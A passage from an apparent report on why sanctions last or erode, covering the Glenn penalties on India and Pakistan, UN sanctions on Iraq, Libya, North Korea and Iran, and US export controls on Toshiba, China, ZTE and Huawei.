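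Commercial interests explain less about how far the relief went. Vickery says the aerospace industry strongly backed both Brownback measures, yet the first left the arms ban in place, and Clinton did not use the second to lift it. American exports to India were nearly three times those to Pakistan in 1997, but in December 1998 Pakistan, not India, got American support for its international loans. Fear of a collapse there explains this better than exporters' profits do.

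The waivers of September 2001 had different causes for the two countries. Wagner's *Bush Waives Nuclear-Related Sanctions on India, Pakistan* reports that officials had said for weeks that Bush was preparing to lift the sanctions on India, and that the September 11 attacks mainly settled what to do about Pakistan. The United States needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban in Afghanistan. For the second time in twenty years, a war there had led it to set aside nuclear penalties on Pakistan. It soon also made exceptions to the separate sanctions it had imposed after Pakistan's 1999 coup.

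India's relief came more slowly and seems to have had both commercial and strategic causes. Its economy had been opening to foreign firms since 1991, and many in Congress had come to see India as a counterweight to China. The two motives are hard to separate after that, because a country that becomes a more valued partner usually becomes a better customer too. The official reasons for the 2025 removals were cooperation on energy, research and supplies of critical minerals. The rule announcing them also noted that India openly possesses nuclear weapons.

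## United Nations sanctions on Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran

United Nations sanctions are much harder to end than the Glenn penalties were. The Security Council can pass a resolution only if at least nine of its 15 members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) votes against it. The same rule applies to imposing, extending and repealing sanctions. How long a sanction lasts therefore depends heavily on whether it continues or expires when the Council can't agree.

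A sanction with no expiry date stays in force until the Security Council votes to end it, and one permanent member can block that vote even when the other 14 members want repeal. International lawyers call this a "reverse veto". When a sanction does have an expiry date, one permanent member can let it lapse by blocking an extension.

Suppose, for illustration, that each permanent member has a 20% chance each year of wanting to end a measure, independently of the others. All five must agree to repeal an open-ended measure, which would happen about once in 3,000 years. A measure that needs yearly renewal has a 33% chance of surviving each year, because all five must want to keep it. The difference is smaller in practice because real governments influence each other and seldom change their minds every year.

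| Target | Breach | Time in force | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Invasion of Kuwait, then failure to prove it had disarmed | August 1990 to May 2003 (12 years 9 months) | Invasion removed the government |
| Libya | Suspected bombing of two airliners | April 1992 to April 1999 (7 years), formally until September 2003 | Libya handed over suspects and later agreed to pay compensation |
| North Korea | Nuclear tests | Since October 2006 (20 years) | Still in force |
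| Iran | Undeclared nuclear work and refusal to stop enriching uranium | December 2006 to January 2016 (9 years), and again since September 2025 | Nuclear deal, then a disputed return |

These cases are well known partly because the sanctions lasted so long, so they are a poor guide to the typical UN sanction.

### Iraq and oil-for-food

The Council banned almost all trade with Iraq on 6 August 1990, four days after Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait. When the war ended in 1991, the Council kept the embargo and demanded that Iraq give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The embargo had no expiry date. Koch and colleagues found that Britain and the United States were the only permanent members that kept demanding complete compliance. But either of them could block repeal alone.

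The embargo impoverished ordinary Iraqis, so the Council allowed an exception, the oil-for-food programme. In December 1996, Iraq began selling oil to buyers who paid into a UN-controlled account, from which the UN paid for food, medicine and other goods it had approved. At first Iraq could sell only $2 billion of oil every six months. The Council raised the limit in 1998 and removed it at the end of 1999, although Iraq had stopped cooperating with inspectors.

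Iraq chose its own buyers and suppliers, and from 2000 it made most of them pay for their contracts. Oil buyers paid a surcharge on each barrel directly to the Iraqi government. Suppliers paid a kickback, typically 10% of the contract, which they could recover by overcharging the UN account that held money meant for Iraqi civilians. For example, a firm selling $10 million of goods could bill the account for $11 million and pass the extra $1 million to Baghdad.

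An independent inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, reported in 2005 that Iraq had sold $64.2 billion of oil under the Oil-for-Food Programme and bought $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. The Iraqi government collected about $229 million in surcharges on the oil and about $1.55 billion in kickbacks on the goods. The kickbacks involved the contracts of 2,253 of the 3,614 suppliers, though some of those firms may not have known what their agents were paying.

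Smuggling outside the programme earned far more, about $11 billion between 1991 and 2003. Much of the smuggled oil went to Jordan and Turkey. The United States tolerated this trade because both countries were partners that had lost much business to the embargo. This fits Early's finding that allies are especially likely to undermine American sanctions through trade.

Iraq also steered contracts towards countries it considered friendly, and Russian companies bought about 30% of the oil. It is hard to know whether this changed Russia's position in the Council, because Iraq already owed Russia billions of dollars from Soviet times and Russia had political reasons to oppose American policy.

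Despite the corruption, Iraq's government could freely spend only about a sixth of the country's oil revenue, or about $13 billion of the roughly $75 billion from legal and smuggled sales. The rest passed through the UN account, which Iraq could use to buy wheat but could not openly use to buy missile parts. By 2000 the sanctions were hurting Iraq's economy much less than in 1995, but they still kept most of the oil money away from its army.

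In 2001 the United States and Britain proposed narrower sanctions that would concentrate on military goods. At the time, any member of the Council's sanctions committee could put a purchase on hold, and by early 2002 the contracts on hold were worth about $5 billion. Under the proposal, Iraq could import any civilian goods except those on a list of items with military uses, and its neighbours would help stop smuggling. Russia threatened a veto in the summer of 2001. The Council adopted the list in May 2002, but did not adopt border controls to stop the smuggling that earned Iraq's government most of its illicit cash.

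The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and the Council lifted the trade embargo two months later.

### Weak sanctions on a target without weapons

In 2001 many people thought the sanctions on Iraq were failing. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it. Iraq had no active programme to make chemical or biological weapons either. The inspectors also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to resume such work once the sanctions ended, and that the oil-for-food programme had saved Iraq's economy from collapse.

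So the sanctions may have worked while they were weakening. They explain little of why the weapons were destroyed in 1991, when the embargo was less than a year and a half old and Iraq had just lost a war. But they may help to explain why Iraq didn't rebuild. It didn't restart its nuclear programme even between December 1998 and November 2002, when inspectors were absent and its income was rising.

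Inspections are a rival explanation, at least for the earlier years. Kittrie's *Averting Catastrophe* (2007) credits the inspections that began in 1991 with keeping Iraq's nuclear programme in check, but also counts Iraq as a case in which sanctions impeded a weapons programme. The effects of inspections and sanctions are hard to separate because Iraq cooperated with inspectors largely to get the sanctions lifted. Much of the evidence for Saddam's intentions comes from interviews with captured officials, so it is weaker than the evidence for what he lacked.

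If the inspectors were right about Saddam Hussein's intentions, the hope of sanctions relief restrained him. Openly rebuilding his weapons programs would have ended that hope, though he could benefit from growing trade without complying fully. If the sanctions had faded completely, he would have had little to lose by rebuilding.

### Libya and relief agreed in advance

The Council sanctioned Libya for terrorism. Investigators suspected Libyan agents of bombing an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland in 1988 and a French one over Niger in 1989, killing a total of 440 people. From April 1992 the Council banned arms sales to Libya and flights to and from the country. It later froze some Libyan assets and banned sales of some oil equipment to Libya, but it never banned purchases of Libyan oil, and European countries kept buying it.

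African governments were the main ones to break with the UN sanctions on Libya. Britain and the United States had insisted on trying the Lockerbie suspects in Scotland or America. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop observing the flight ban in September unless the two governments accepted a trial in a neutral country. In August Britain and the United States agreed to a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands.

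The Council then passed a resolution to suspend the sanctions automatically as soon as the UN Secretary-General reported that the suspects had arrived and that Libya had satisfied French investigators. The suspects arrived on 5 April 1999, and the suspension took effect the same day. No permanent member could veto the suspension because the Council didn't need to vote again.

Formal repeal took another four years. Libya first had to accept responsibility for its officials' actions and agree to pay up to $10 million for each of the 270 people killed at Lockerbie. The reverse veto then let France, as a permanent member, hold up the vote for several weeks while families of the victims on the French airliner sought a better settlement.

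The compensation was a heavier penalty for Libya than handing over the suspects would have been, and conditional relief can deter only if the penalty is heavier in this way. Libya tied 40% of the money to the repeal of UN sanctions, another 40% to the end of American trade sanctions, and the rest to its removal from the American list of state sponsors of terrorism. These terms gave families who might otherwise have opposed relief a financial reason to support it.

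In December 2003, three months after the repeal, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Officials in the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq. Martin Indyk, a diplomat under President Clinton, replied that Libya had offered in secret talks in 1999 to surrender its programmes. Kittrie also counts Libya among the cases in which sanctions, or the prospect of them, impeded a weapons programme.

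The UN sanctions are unlikely to have been the direct cause of Libya's disarmament. They were not imposed because of its weapons, and Libya began buying uranium enrichment equipment from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan while the sanctions were in force. They had been suspended for more than four years when Libya disarmed. American sanctions are a more likely cause, because they were still keeping American companies out of Libya's ageing oil industry.

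Still, those sanctions had been in place since the 1980s, so they don't explain why Libya agreed to a deal in 2003. The invasion of Iraq and the October seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya explain the timing better. I'd guess sanctions gave Libya a reason to want a deal, and these events made it settle sooner.

### North Korea and the expert panel

The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea on 14 October 2006, five days after its first nuclear test. They were mild at first, and Kittrie judged them weaker than sanctions the Council had imposed for lesser threats. In 2016 and 2017, after further tests, the Council banned most of North Korea's exports, including coal and textiles, capped its oil imports, and told other countries to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. North Korea's recorded exports fell by more than 80% in 2018, but it kept its weapons. The sanctions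 mostly grew stronger for over a decade, whereas in the deterrence formula they decay over time.

The UN sanctions on North Korea have no expiry date, but the panel that monitored them needed regular renewal. The Security Council created this panel of eight experts in 2009 to analyse reports of violations and recommend people and companies for sanctions, and renewed it unanimously for 14 years (Davenport, 2024, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*).

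Russia's interests changed after it invaded Ukraine. It came under heavy sanctions itself and began to use North Korean munitions and missiles, which UN sanctions forbid North Korea to export. When the panel's mandate came up for renewal in early 2024, Russia proposed that all the sanctions should also expire unless the Council renewed them every year. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) describes the negotiations. The United States wouldn't accept yearly expiry, but it offered to keep the panel's midterm report confidential and to have the Council review by April 2025 whether the sanctions were still appropriate.

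Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate on 28 March 2024. Thirteen members voted for it and China abstained. According to the UN account of the meeting, Russia's ambassador said the sanctions had achieved none of their aims and burdened ordinary North Koreans. The American representative said the real reason for the veto was the panel's recent reporting on Russia's violations. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed".

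Russia could have both thought the sanctions pointless and wanted to hide its arms purchases. But the yearly expiry it demanded would have let it end every sanction on North Korea by itself a year later. The other permanent members could refuse that demand, so Russia ended the one part of the system that needed its consent to continue.

The UN panel of experts on North Korea closed on 30 April 2024, but the sanctions and the committee that oversees them remain. The committee amended an entry on its sanctions list as recently as 13 November 2026, according to the UN notice *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

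In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its September 2026 report covers the North Korean workers whom other countries should have sent home by 2019. FCDO's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, a release from Britain's foreign ministry, gives the report's main estimates. Between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans still work abroad, nearly all in China and Russia, and some build military drones in Russian factories. They earned between $450 million and $800 million in 2025, and their government took almost all of it. Their total earnings were equivalent to roughly a sixth to a quarter of North Korea's recorded exports in 2016, before the harshest sanctions.

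The wide ranges reflect how much the monitors don't know. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) says that the team relies on information from its member governments and public sources, and that it can't verify every media report it uses. The team notified 35 countries before publication and printed new information from those that replied. But all its members are American allies or partners, and the two countries that host most of the workers don't belong to it. The old panel included Russian and Chinese experts, who sometimes obstructed it, but their presence made its findings harder to dismiss as Western claims.

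Attia and Grauvogel found that sanctions tend to last longer when the sender invests in monitoring. North Korea's sanctions have so far remained in force despite the loss of their UN monitors, because any permanent member of the Security Council can veto their repeal.

### Iran and the reversed veto

The International Atomic Energy Agency found in June 2003 that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. The Security Council took no action for more than three years. It then imposed sanctions in December 2006 and March 2007, which Kittrie ranks among the weakest it had ever enacted. Later rounds were tougher, and the United States and the European Union added much broader sanctions on Iran's oil and banks.

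The 2015 nuclear deal relieved most of that pressure through a compromise. The Council had demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, but the deal allowed enrichment up to 3.67% under close inspection. According to a UN summary, the resolution that put the deal into effect ended the sanctions once inspectors had reported favourably, and was itself to expire after ten years, which would remove Iran's nuclear programme from the Council's agenda.

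Under the ordinary rule, lifting the sanctions would have been very risky for senders, because Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution to restore them. Snapback removed that risk. Any state still taking part in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was significantly failing to perform its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If it didn't, the old sanctions came back. Iran's supporters now had to win the votes, and any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution.

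The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal and restored its own sanctions in 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Iran began exceeding those limits in 2019. Its oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand by 2020. They then recovered to around 1.5 million, mostly through discounted sales to China, while the American sanctions stayed in force.

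The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but 13 of the Council's 15 members held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal, and the Secretary-General did not restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the deal, triggered snapback in August 2025. The resolution that gave them this power was due to expire on 18 October. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations.

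On 19 September, according to the UN account, a resolution to continue the sanctions relief got four votes in favour, with nine against and two abstentions. That was too few to pass even without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month extension of the deal, which failed by the same margin. According to the UN account of that meeting, Russia cited a new agreement between Iran and the inspectors as a sign of serious progress, while France said Iran had refused concrete steps. Slovenia objected that the extension set no conditions.

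The earlier UN sanctions on Iran returned on 27 September 2025, according to those who accept that the procedure was valid. They freeze Iranian assets, ban arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles.

### Who recognises the returned sanctions

The UN Secretariat, which runs the organisation's daily work, treats the sanctions as back in force and has reinstated the sanctions list, according to the UN account of a Council meeting in June 2026. Britain, France, Germany and the United States agree, and the EU restored its own sanctions within days of the snapback. Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026) reports that Bahrain, Denmark, Greece, Latvia and the United Arab Emirates also backed a joint call to enforce the UN measures. The Emirates' support matters because goods have long passed through the country on their way to Iran.

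Russia and China say that snapback never took effect and that Resolution 2231, which provided for it, expired on 18 October 2025. Iran agrees and repeated this view in a letter to the UN on 2 December 2026, according to the Tehran Times article *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*. Pakistan and Somalia have abstained in recent votes on the subject, but their abstentions don't show whether they will enforce the sanctions.

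Snapback kept Russia and China from vetoing the return of UN sanctions in the Council, but each country still enforces the sanctions at its own borders. Russia and China reject these sanctions and are among Iran's most important suppliers and customers, so the arms ban may have little effect on the trade that matters most. Nobody can yet measure how much the returned sanctions hurt Iran, because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026 and the United States has since tightened its own sanctions, which together have caused much larger losses.

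The split has also stopped the UN from monitoring the sanctions. Snapback revived a committee and authorised a panel of experts for one year, but appointing the experts required consensus. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that Russia and China rejected eight candidates, and that the committee has had no chair in 2026 because Council members haven't agreed on who should lead such bodies. On 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed a one-year extension of the panel, which would otherwise have passed with 11 votes, and the panel expired without ever having any members.

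Permanent members can't veto procedural decisions, which need nine votes, so the Council has repeatedly met to discuss Iran over Russian and Chinese objections. No country has a veto on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency either. In September 2026 the board voted 23–3 to refer Iran to the Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. But the Council can't respond with new sanctions unless Russia and China allow it.

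The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) withdrew its inspectors during the attacks on Iran in June 2025, and Iran has since kept them from verifying its stock of 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that in October 2026 they could work only at the Bushehr power plant. Without inspections, even a sender that wanted to reward compliance would have trouble confirming it, much as the Security Council did with Iraq.

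Iran also has reason to doubt that relief would last. It lost most of its relief in 2018 while complying with the deal, and its nuclear sites have since been attacked. New America's *When Force Replaces Frameworks* (2026) argues that states watching this will prepare to survive pressure rather than rely on agreements. In the deterrence formula, they would be trying to make bite decay faster. Snapback may make this worse, because companies have less reason to invest in a country whose sanctions can return within 30 days. But senders might never have lifted the sanctions in 2015 without it.

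France has said it will study other ways to enforce the sanctions. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* raises the possibility of a team outside the UN, like the one for North Korea. Such a team could trace shipments and name the companies involved, but its task would be harder than the North Korean team's because Russia and China deny that the sanctions on Iran exist. Both countries still sit on the committee that maintains the North Korean sanctions list, so other governments can accuse them of breaking rules they helped to make.

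## Technology controls and penalised companies, from Toshiba to Huawei

When a sender penalises a foreign company rather than a state, it usually also hurts some firms in its own country that buy from the company or sell to it. The United States was the main sender in the best-known cases. It lifted a seven-year penalty on one Chinese company, ZTE, after 89 days, and it has kept another, Huawei, under restrictions since 2019.

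### Toshiba Machine and its parent

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms company, supplied the controllers. Japan and Norway both belonged to CoCom, a group of Western governments that had agreed not to sell such equipment to communist states. American officials believed the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. How much they helped is disputed, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

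The sales became public in 1987. On 30 June the Senate voted 92–5 to ban all Toshiba and Kongsberg products from the United States for two to five years. The ban would have covered the computers, televisions and memory chips of Toshiba Corporation, which owned just over half of Toshiba Machine but had not made the sales itself.

Much of the opposition came from Toshiba's American customers. Electronics firms that had designed Toshiba's chips and printers into their own products told Congress that they couldn't quickly replace them. Toshiba's American employees campaigned against the ban, and the company hired well-connected lobbyists. The Reagan administration also opposed the sanctions bills, preferring to let Japan and Norway tighten their own laws. In a statement (Reagan Library, 1987), it welcomed Japan's heavier criminal penalties and stricter licensing, and an export control law that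 Norway was about to introduce.

At the end of March 1988, House and Senate negotiators agreed on much narrower penalties. The Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba* reported that they had agreed to ban imports from Toshiba Machine for three years and to bar the US government from buying the parent company's products for the same period. The parent, Toshiba Corporation, could still sell to everyone else in America. Japan's trade minister still called the penalties "deplorable", because Japan had already punished the company. That punishment was light, as a Tokyo court had fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000 at the time, and given two of its managers suspended sentences.

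President Reagan signed the law in August 1988, but Toshiba Machine shipped millions of dollars' worth of machinery to the United States over the next four months. According to *Toshiba Still Exports to U.S. Despite Ban* (Los Angeles Times, 1988), the White House had not yet told the Customs Service how to apply the ban because it wanted to issue the rules for the whole thousand-page trade law at once. *Executive Order 12661* (National Archives, 1988) put the ban into effect on 28 December, with exceptions for spare parts, components that American manufacturers needed, and goods sold under older contracts.

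The sanctions then ran their full term. The Customs Service's *Removal of Toshiba Sanction Regulations* (1996) confirms that they expired on 28 December 1991. The agency didn't delete the obsolete rules until June 1996.

Toshiba's customers weakened the sanction a great deal in the nine months before Congress agreed on its terms. Once it was law, they had little left to lobby for, because the exceptions covered most of what they needed. A duration study would record only a three-year sanction that didn't erode. Toshiba Machine couldn't shorten the ban by good behaviour, because Congress had fixed the term in advance. The statutory note reproduced by Justia lists the sanctions as mandatory.

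The affair affected the rules for other companies long after the penalty on Toshiba Machine ended. Before the disclosure, American exporters had been winning the argument for looser controls, with support from a National Academy of Sciences report. Multinational Monitor (1987) observed that the Toshiba disclosure had "taken the wind out of their sails". Under the 1988 compromise, future violators of the CoCom rules also faced import bans of two to five years, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Congress repealed most of the surrounding law in 2018, but a section on multilateral export control violations still appears in the U.S. Code's *Export Administration* (2020).

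### China after 1989

On 3 and 4 June 1989 Chinese troops killed hundreds of people, and possibly far more, while clearing protesters from central Beijing. The United States suspended arms sales to China the next day, and the European Community announced an arms embargo later that month. In February 1990 Congress wrote a set of restrictions into law. Governments imposed all these measures in response to the same event, so its severity can't explain why some lasted so much longer than others.

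| Restriction | Who could end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Delay of World Bank loans | The bank's main shareholders | Eased from 1990 |
| No American satellites on Chinese rockets | US president, by waiver | Waived from December 1989, tightened in March 1999 |
| No American arms sales | US president, by waiver | Still in force |
| European arms embargo | All member governments together | Still in force |

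American companies wanted to launch satellites from China because its rockets were cheap and Western launchers had long queues. President George H. W. Bush cleared three satellites in December 1989, six months after the killings, and he and President Clinton kept granting waivers through the 1990s. The same section of the 1990 law contained the arms ban, which a president could also waive in the national interest, but none has reopened ordinary arms sales. American firms pressed for each satellite waiver, while almost nobody in Washington wanted to be responsible for arming China.

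The satellite trade also weakened a separate set of sanctions. In June 1991 the United States penalised two Chinese companies for helping Pakistan acquire M-11 ballistic missiles, and held up some satellite exports as part of the penalty. It lifted the sanctions in March 1992, after China promised to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict missile exports. In August 1993 the United States concluded that China had sent Pakistan more M-11 equipment, and imposed new sanctions for two years. The satellite maker Hughes stood to lose Chinese orders, and its chief executive lobbied Clinton to relent. Clinton waived the sanctions from November 1994, in return for China's promise to stop exporting missiles of this class.

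The first set of sanctions lasted nine months and the second 14. Their endings fall somewhere between Chinese compliance and American capitulation. China twice promised to end missile exports, which was most of what the United States wanted. But by Washington's own account China broke the first promise within a year and a half, and Pakistan kept what it had received. In 1999 American intelligence officials said publicly that Pakistan had M-11 missiles from China. China came close to being Iklé's cheater who breaks even, because it won relief with promises while its customer kept the goods.

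The launches then led to a violation by American companies. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American firm Loral crashed just after take-off and killed people on the ground. Insurers wanted an outside review, which Loral led with help from Hughes. The findings reached the Chinese without the export licence that the US government said they needed. Hughes had given the Chinese similar advice after a failed launch in 1995. The advice mattered because space rockets and long-range missiles share much of their technology.

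In February 1998, Clinton signed a waiver allowing China to launch another Loral satellite, while the Justice Department was still investigating the company. Loral's chairman was a major donor to Clinton's party. No inquiry established that his donations had bought the waiver, but the suspicion turned Congress against the system for licensing satellite exports. In October 1998, Congress moved commercial satellites onto the list of military goods, which put the State Department in charge of licensing them from March 1999.

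Loral settled for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought the Hughes satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003. The new licensing rules cost the industry more than these settlements. In February 1999 the government refused a licence for one Hughes satellite deal worth about $450 million. European manufacturers began to build satellites without American parts, and China launched one of them in 2007. When Congress relaxed the satellite rules for most countries in 2013, it kept the ban on sales to China.

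The European arms embargo has lasted without any such scandal. France and Germany tried to end it in 2004 and 2005, but the US Congress threatened to restrict technology sales to Europe, and in March 2005 China passed a law authorising force against Taiwan. Other European governments became unwilling to lift the embargo, which can't end unless all of them agree. But the embargo is a single sentence in a political declaration and doesn't define "arms", so each government interprets it in its own way. European firms have sold China helicopters and marine engines that its armed forces can use.

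### ZTE's 89 days

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, shipped American equipment to Iran for years in breach of the US embargo. It also shipped telecoms equipment illegally to North Korea. The Federal Register's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018) describes how ZTE tried to hide the shipments. Its legal department wrote a memorandum in 2011 discussing ways around the American rules, and the chief executive approved it. In early 2016, when investigators were already asking questions, ZTE set up a team to destroy records of its Iranian business. Each member risked a fine of 1 million yuan, about $150,000, for talking about the work.

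In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. It paid $892 million. The US government suspended the remaining $300 million and a seven-year denial order, which would bar the company from receiving goods or technology covered by US export rules. Both would take effect only if ZTE broke the terms of its settlement.

ZTE broke the settlement terms almost immediately. It had told the government that it was disciplining 39 employees involved in the scheme. When the Commerce Department asked for proof in February 2018, ZTE conceded that it had never sent the letters of reprimand. All but one of the employees had received their bonuses. The department could have collected the suspended $300 million, but it reasoned that because the $892 million penalty hadn't made ZTE honest, another fine was "unlikely to lead to the company's reform". It activated the denial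 order on 15 April.

ZTE depended on American chips and software and had no quick substitute for them. On 9 May it told investors that "the major operating activities of the company have ceased" (Meyer, 2018, *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*). DW noted that the ban came as trade relations between Washington and Beijing were steadily worsening.

Four days after ZTE's notice, President Trump announced that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get the company back into business. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the new settlement in June followed discussions between Trump and the Chinese government. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department gave ZTE's customers some relief before the company got any, by letting suppliers keep supporting its existing networks and phones.

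In June the Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored the ban, but negotiators from the two houses dropped the provision. ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke the rules again. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, ended the ban on 13 July with its *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018).

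### Erosion or a successful bargain

The case for erosion starts with the denial order lasting only 89 days of its seven-year term, or about 3.5%. In April the department had said that another fine wouldn't reform ZTE, but in June it accepted a much larger one. ZTE's offence hadn't changed in those eight weeks, but the president now wanted something from China, and he could get the order lifted without asking Congress. On this reading, ZTE resembles Pakistan in 1981 and 2001, when Washington set a penalty aside because it needed Pakistan's government for something else.

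The Commerce Department (2018) presented the settlement as a success, and its terms were severe. ZTE had to replace its entire board and senior leadership. For ten years it had to accept a team of compliance monitors chosen by the department and answerable to it. The department could also activate a new denial order during those ten years. This was the kind of conditional relief Iacoviello recommends, and the department lifted the ban promptly once ZTE had provided the required money.

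The penalty also far exceeded what ZTE had gained. ZTE had won contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars in Iran. If they came to $500 million and a fifth of that was profit, ZTE gained $100 million and paid about $1.9 billion, not counting the escrow. At those figures, a company should expect to lose money on the violation if it puts its chance of being caught above about 5%.

Both readings are partly right, because the United States made two threats. It threatened to make a company that traded illegally with Iran and lied about it pay more than it had earned, and the settlement made that threat more believable. It also threatened to cut off a company that broke its probation from American technology for seven years. That threat became less believable, and ZTE's new ten-year probation relies on it. A company in ZTE's position might now expect a denial order to last only until its government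 strikes a deal.

The outcome is hard to call a capitulation by this report's definitions. The April 2018 order made no demand that ZTE could meet, so the sender could give up only the length of the term. ZTE then met every condition for release that the department set in June. The weak point was the original penalty, which was severe enough to destroy the company. A government that wants a violator to reform, or whose own firms sell to it, will be reluctant to enforce such a penalty. If the law had offered a partial ban of a year or two, the department might have been able to keep it in place for the full term.

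### Huawei on the Entity List

Huawei, a much larger company than ZTE, faced similar accusations. American prosecutors charged it with misleading banks about its business in Iran and with stealing trade secrets. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List. In 2020 the department extended the licence requirement to certain products made abroad with American technology or software. That cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese factories that made the best chips it had designed.

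The controls had large exceptions from the start. Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC* cites figures released by Congress showing that the Commerce Department approved 113 of 169 applications to export to Huawei between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) valued those licences at $61 billion or more, and its chairman complained that the department seemed to refuse few, if any, licences for Huawei.

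That figure overstates how much trade resumed. A licence caps what a company may ship over several years, and exporters often ship much less. Huawei said it bought about $11 billion of goods from American companies in 2018, so $61 billion would have covered more than five years of purchases at that rate. The department warned that the numbers were "an arbitrary snapshot in time", according to Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021).

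Other counts give a different impression of how strict the department was. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Approved More than $23B of Tech Licenses to Blacklisted Companies* found that officials denied only 8% of a later batch of applications for companies on the list. But officials can return an application without deciding it, which stops the sale without counting as a denial. According to Mobile World Live, from 2018 to 2023 the department approved licences worth $335 billion for Chinese parties on the Entity List and denied, revoked or returned applications worth $545 billion, so it approved about 38% by value.

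The type of goods the department approved matters as much as the amount. Its examples of approved sales to Huawei were exercise equipment, office furniture and simple parts such as touchscreen sensors. Licences for such goods restore some of American firms' sales without helping Huawei to make advanced chips. But the department also let Intel and Qualcomm sell Huawei processors for laptops and phones, which are less clearly harmless.

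Officials tightened the export controls on Huawei over time, though such controls often weaken with age. By early 2023 the department had reportedly stopped granting new licences. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, which embarrassed the officials who had meant to prevent it. In the first half of 2024 the department revoked eight licences, and Alper of Reuters reported that Intel's and Qualcomm's were among them. The government still enforces the rules against third parties. In 2026 it fined the German firm Bosch about $36 million for unlicensed sales of sensors and software to Huawei, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The fine was half the value of the sales, so they were worth about $72 million. Bosch had reported itself, which lowered the penalty.

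On 24 November 2026 a New York jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. It acquitted the company of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge. Huawei expects to appeal. The Korea Times' *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (2026) reports that Huawei could have to pay billions of dollars when the judge sentences it in September 2027. By the time of the verdict, Huawei had spent seven and a half years on the Entity List without a conviction. This suggests that the listing is largely a precaution and only partly a punishment for what Huawei did in Iran.

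### How much the controls still hurt Huawei

Huawei's revenue fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, partly because the controls had forced it to sell its cheaper phone brand, Honor. By 2025 revenue had recovered to 881 billion yuan ($126 billion), according to *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* (Ganglani, 2026). Dexter Tiff Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told Ganglani that the sanctions had made Beijing "double down" on supporting the company.

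But the United States wanted the controls to keep advanced chips from Huawei, and revenue is a poor measure of that. A company can replace lost phone sales with cars, software and government contracts without making better chips. Huawei is still short of advanced chips. Eric Xu, one of its chairmen, said in September 2026 that it couldn't make enough AI chips and servers to meet demand even in mainland China. So the controls no longer hold down Huawei's total sales, but they still seem to limit what it can produce.

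The controls probably also sped up the search for substitutes. Before 2019, Huawei had little commercial reason to buy from weaker Chinese suppliers. Once it couldn't count on American suppliers, it had to help the Chinese firms improve, and they can now sell to other customers too. China was already subsidising its chip industry, so some of this would have happened anyway. In the deterrence formula, bite therefore decays at different speeds for different goods. Huawei replaced ordinary parts within a few years, but after seven years it has only partly replaced the most advanced chips.

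### Customers, rivals, discretion and threat

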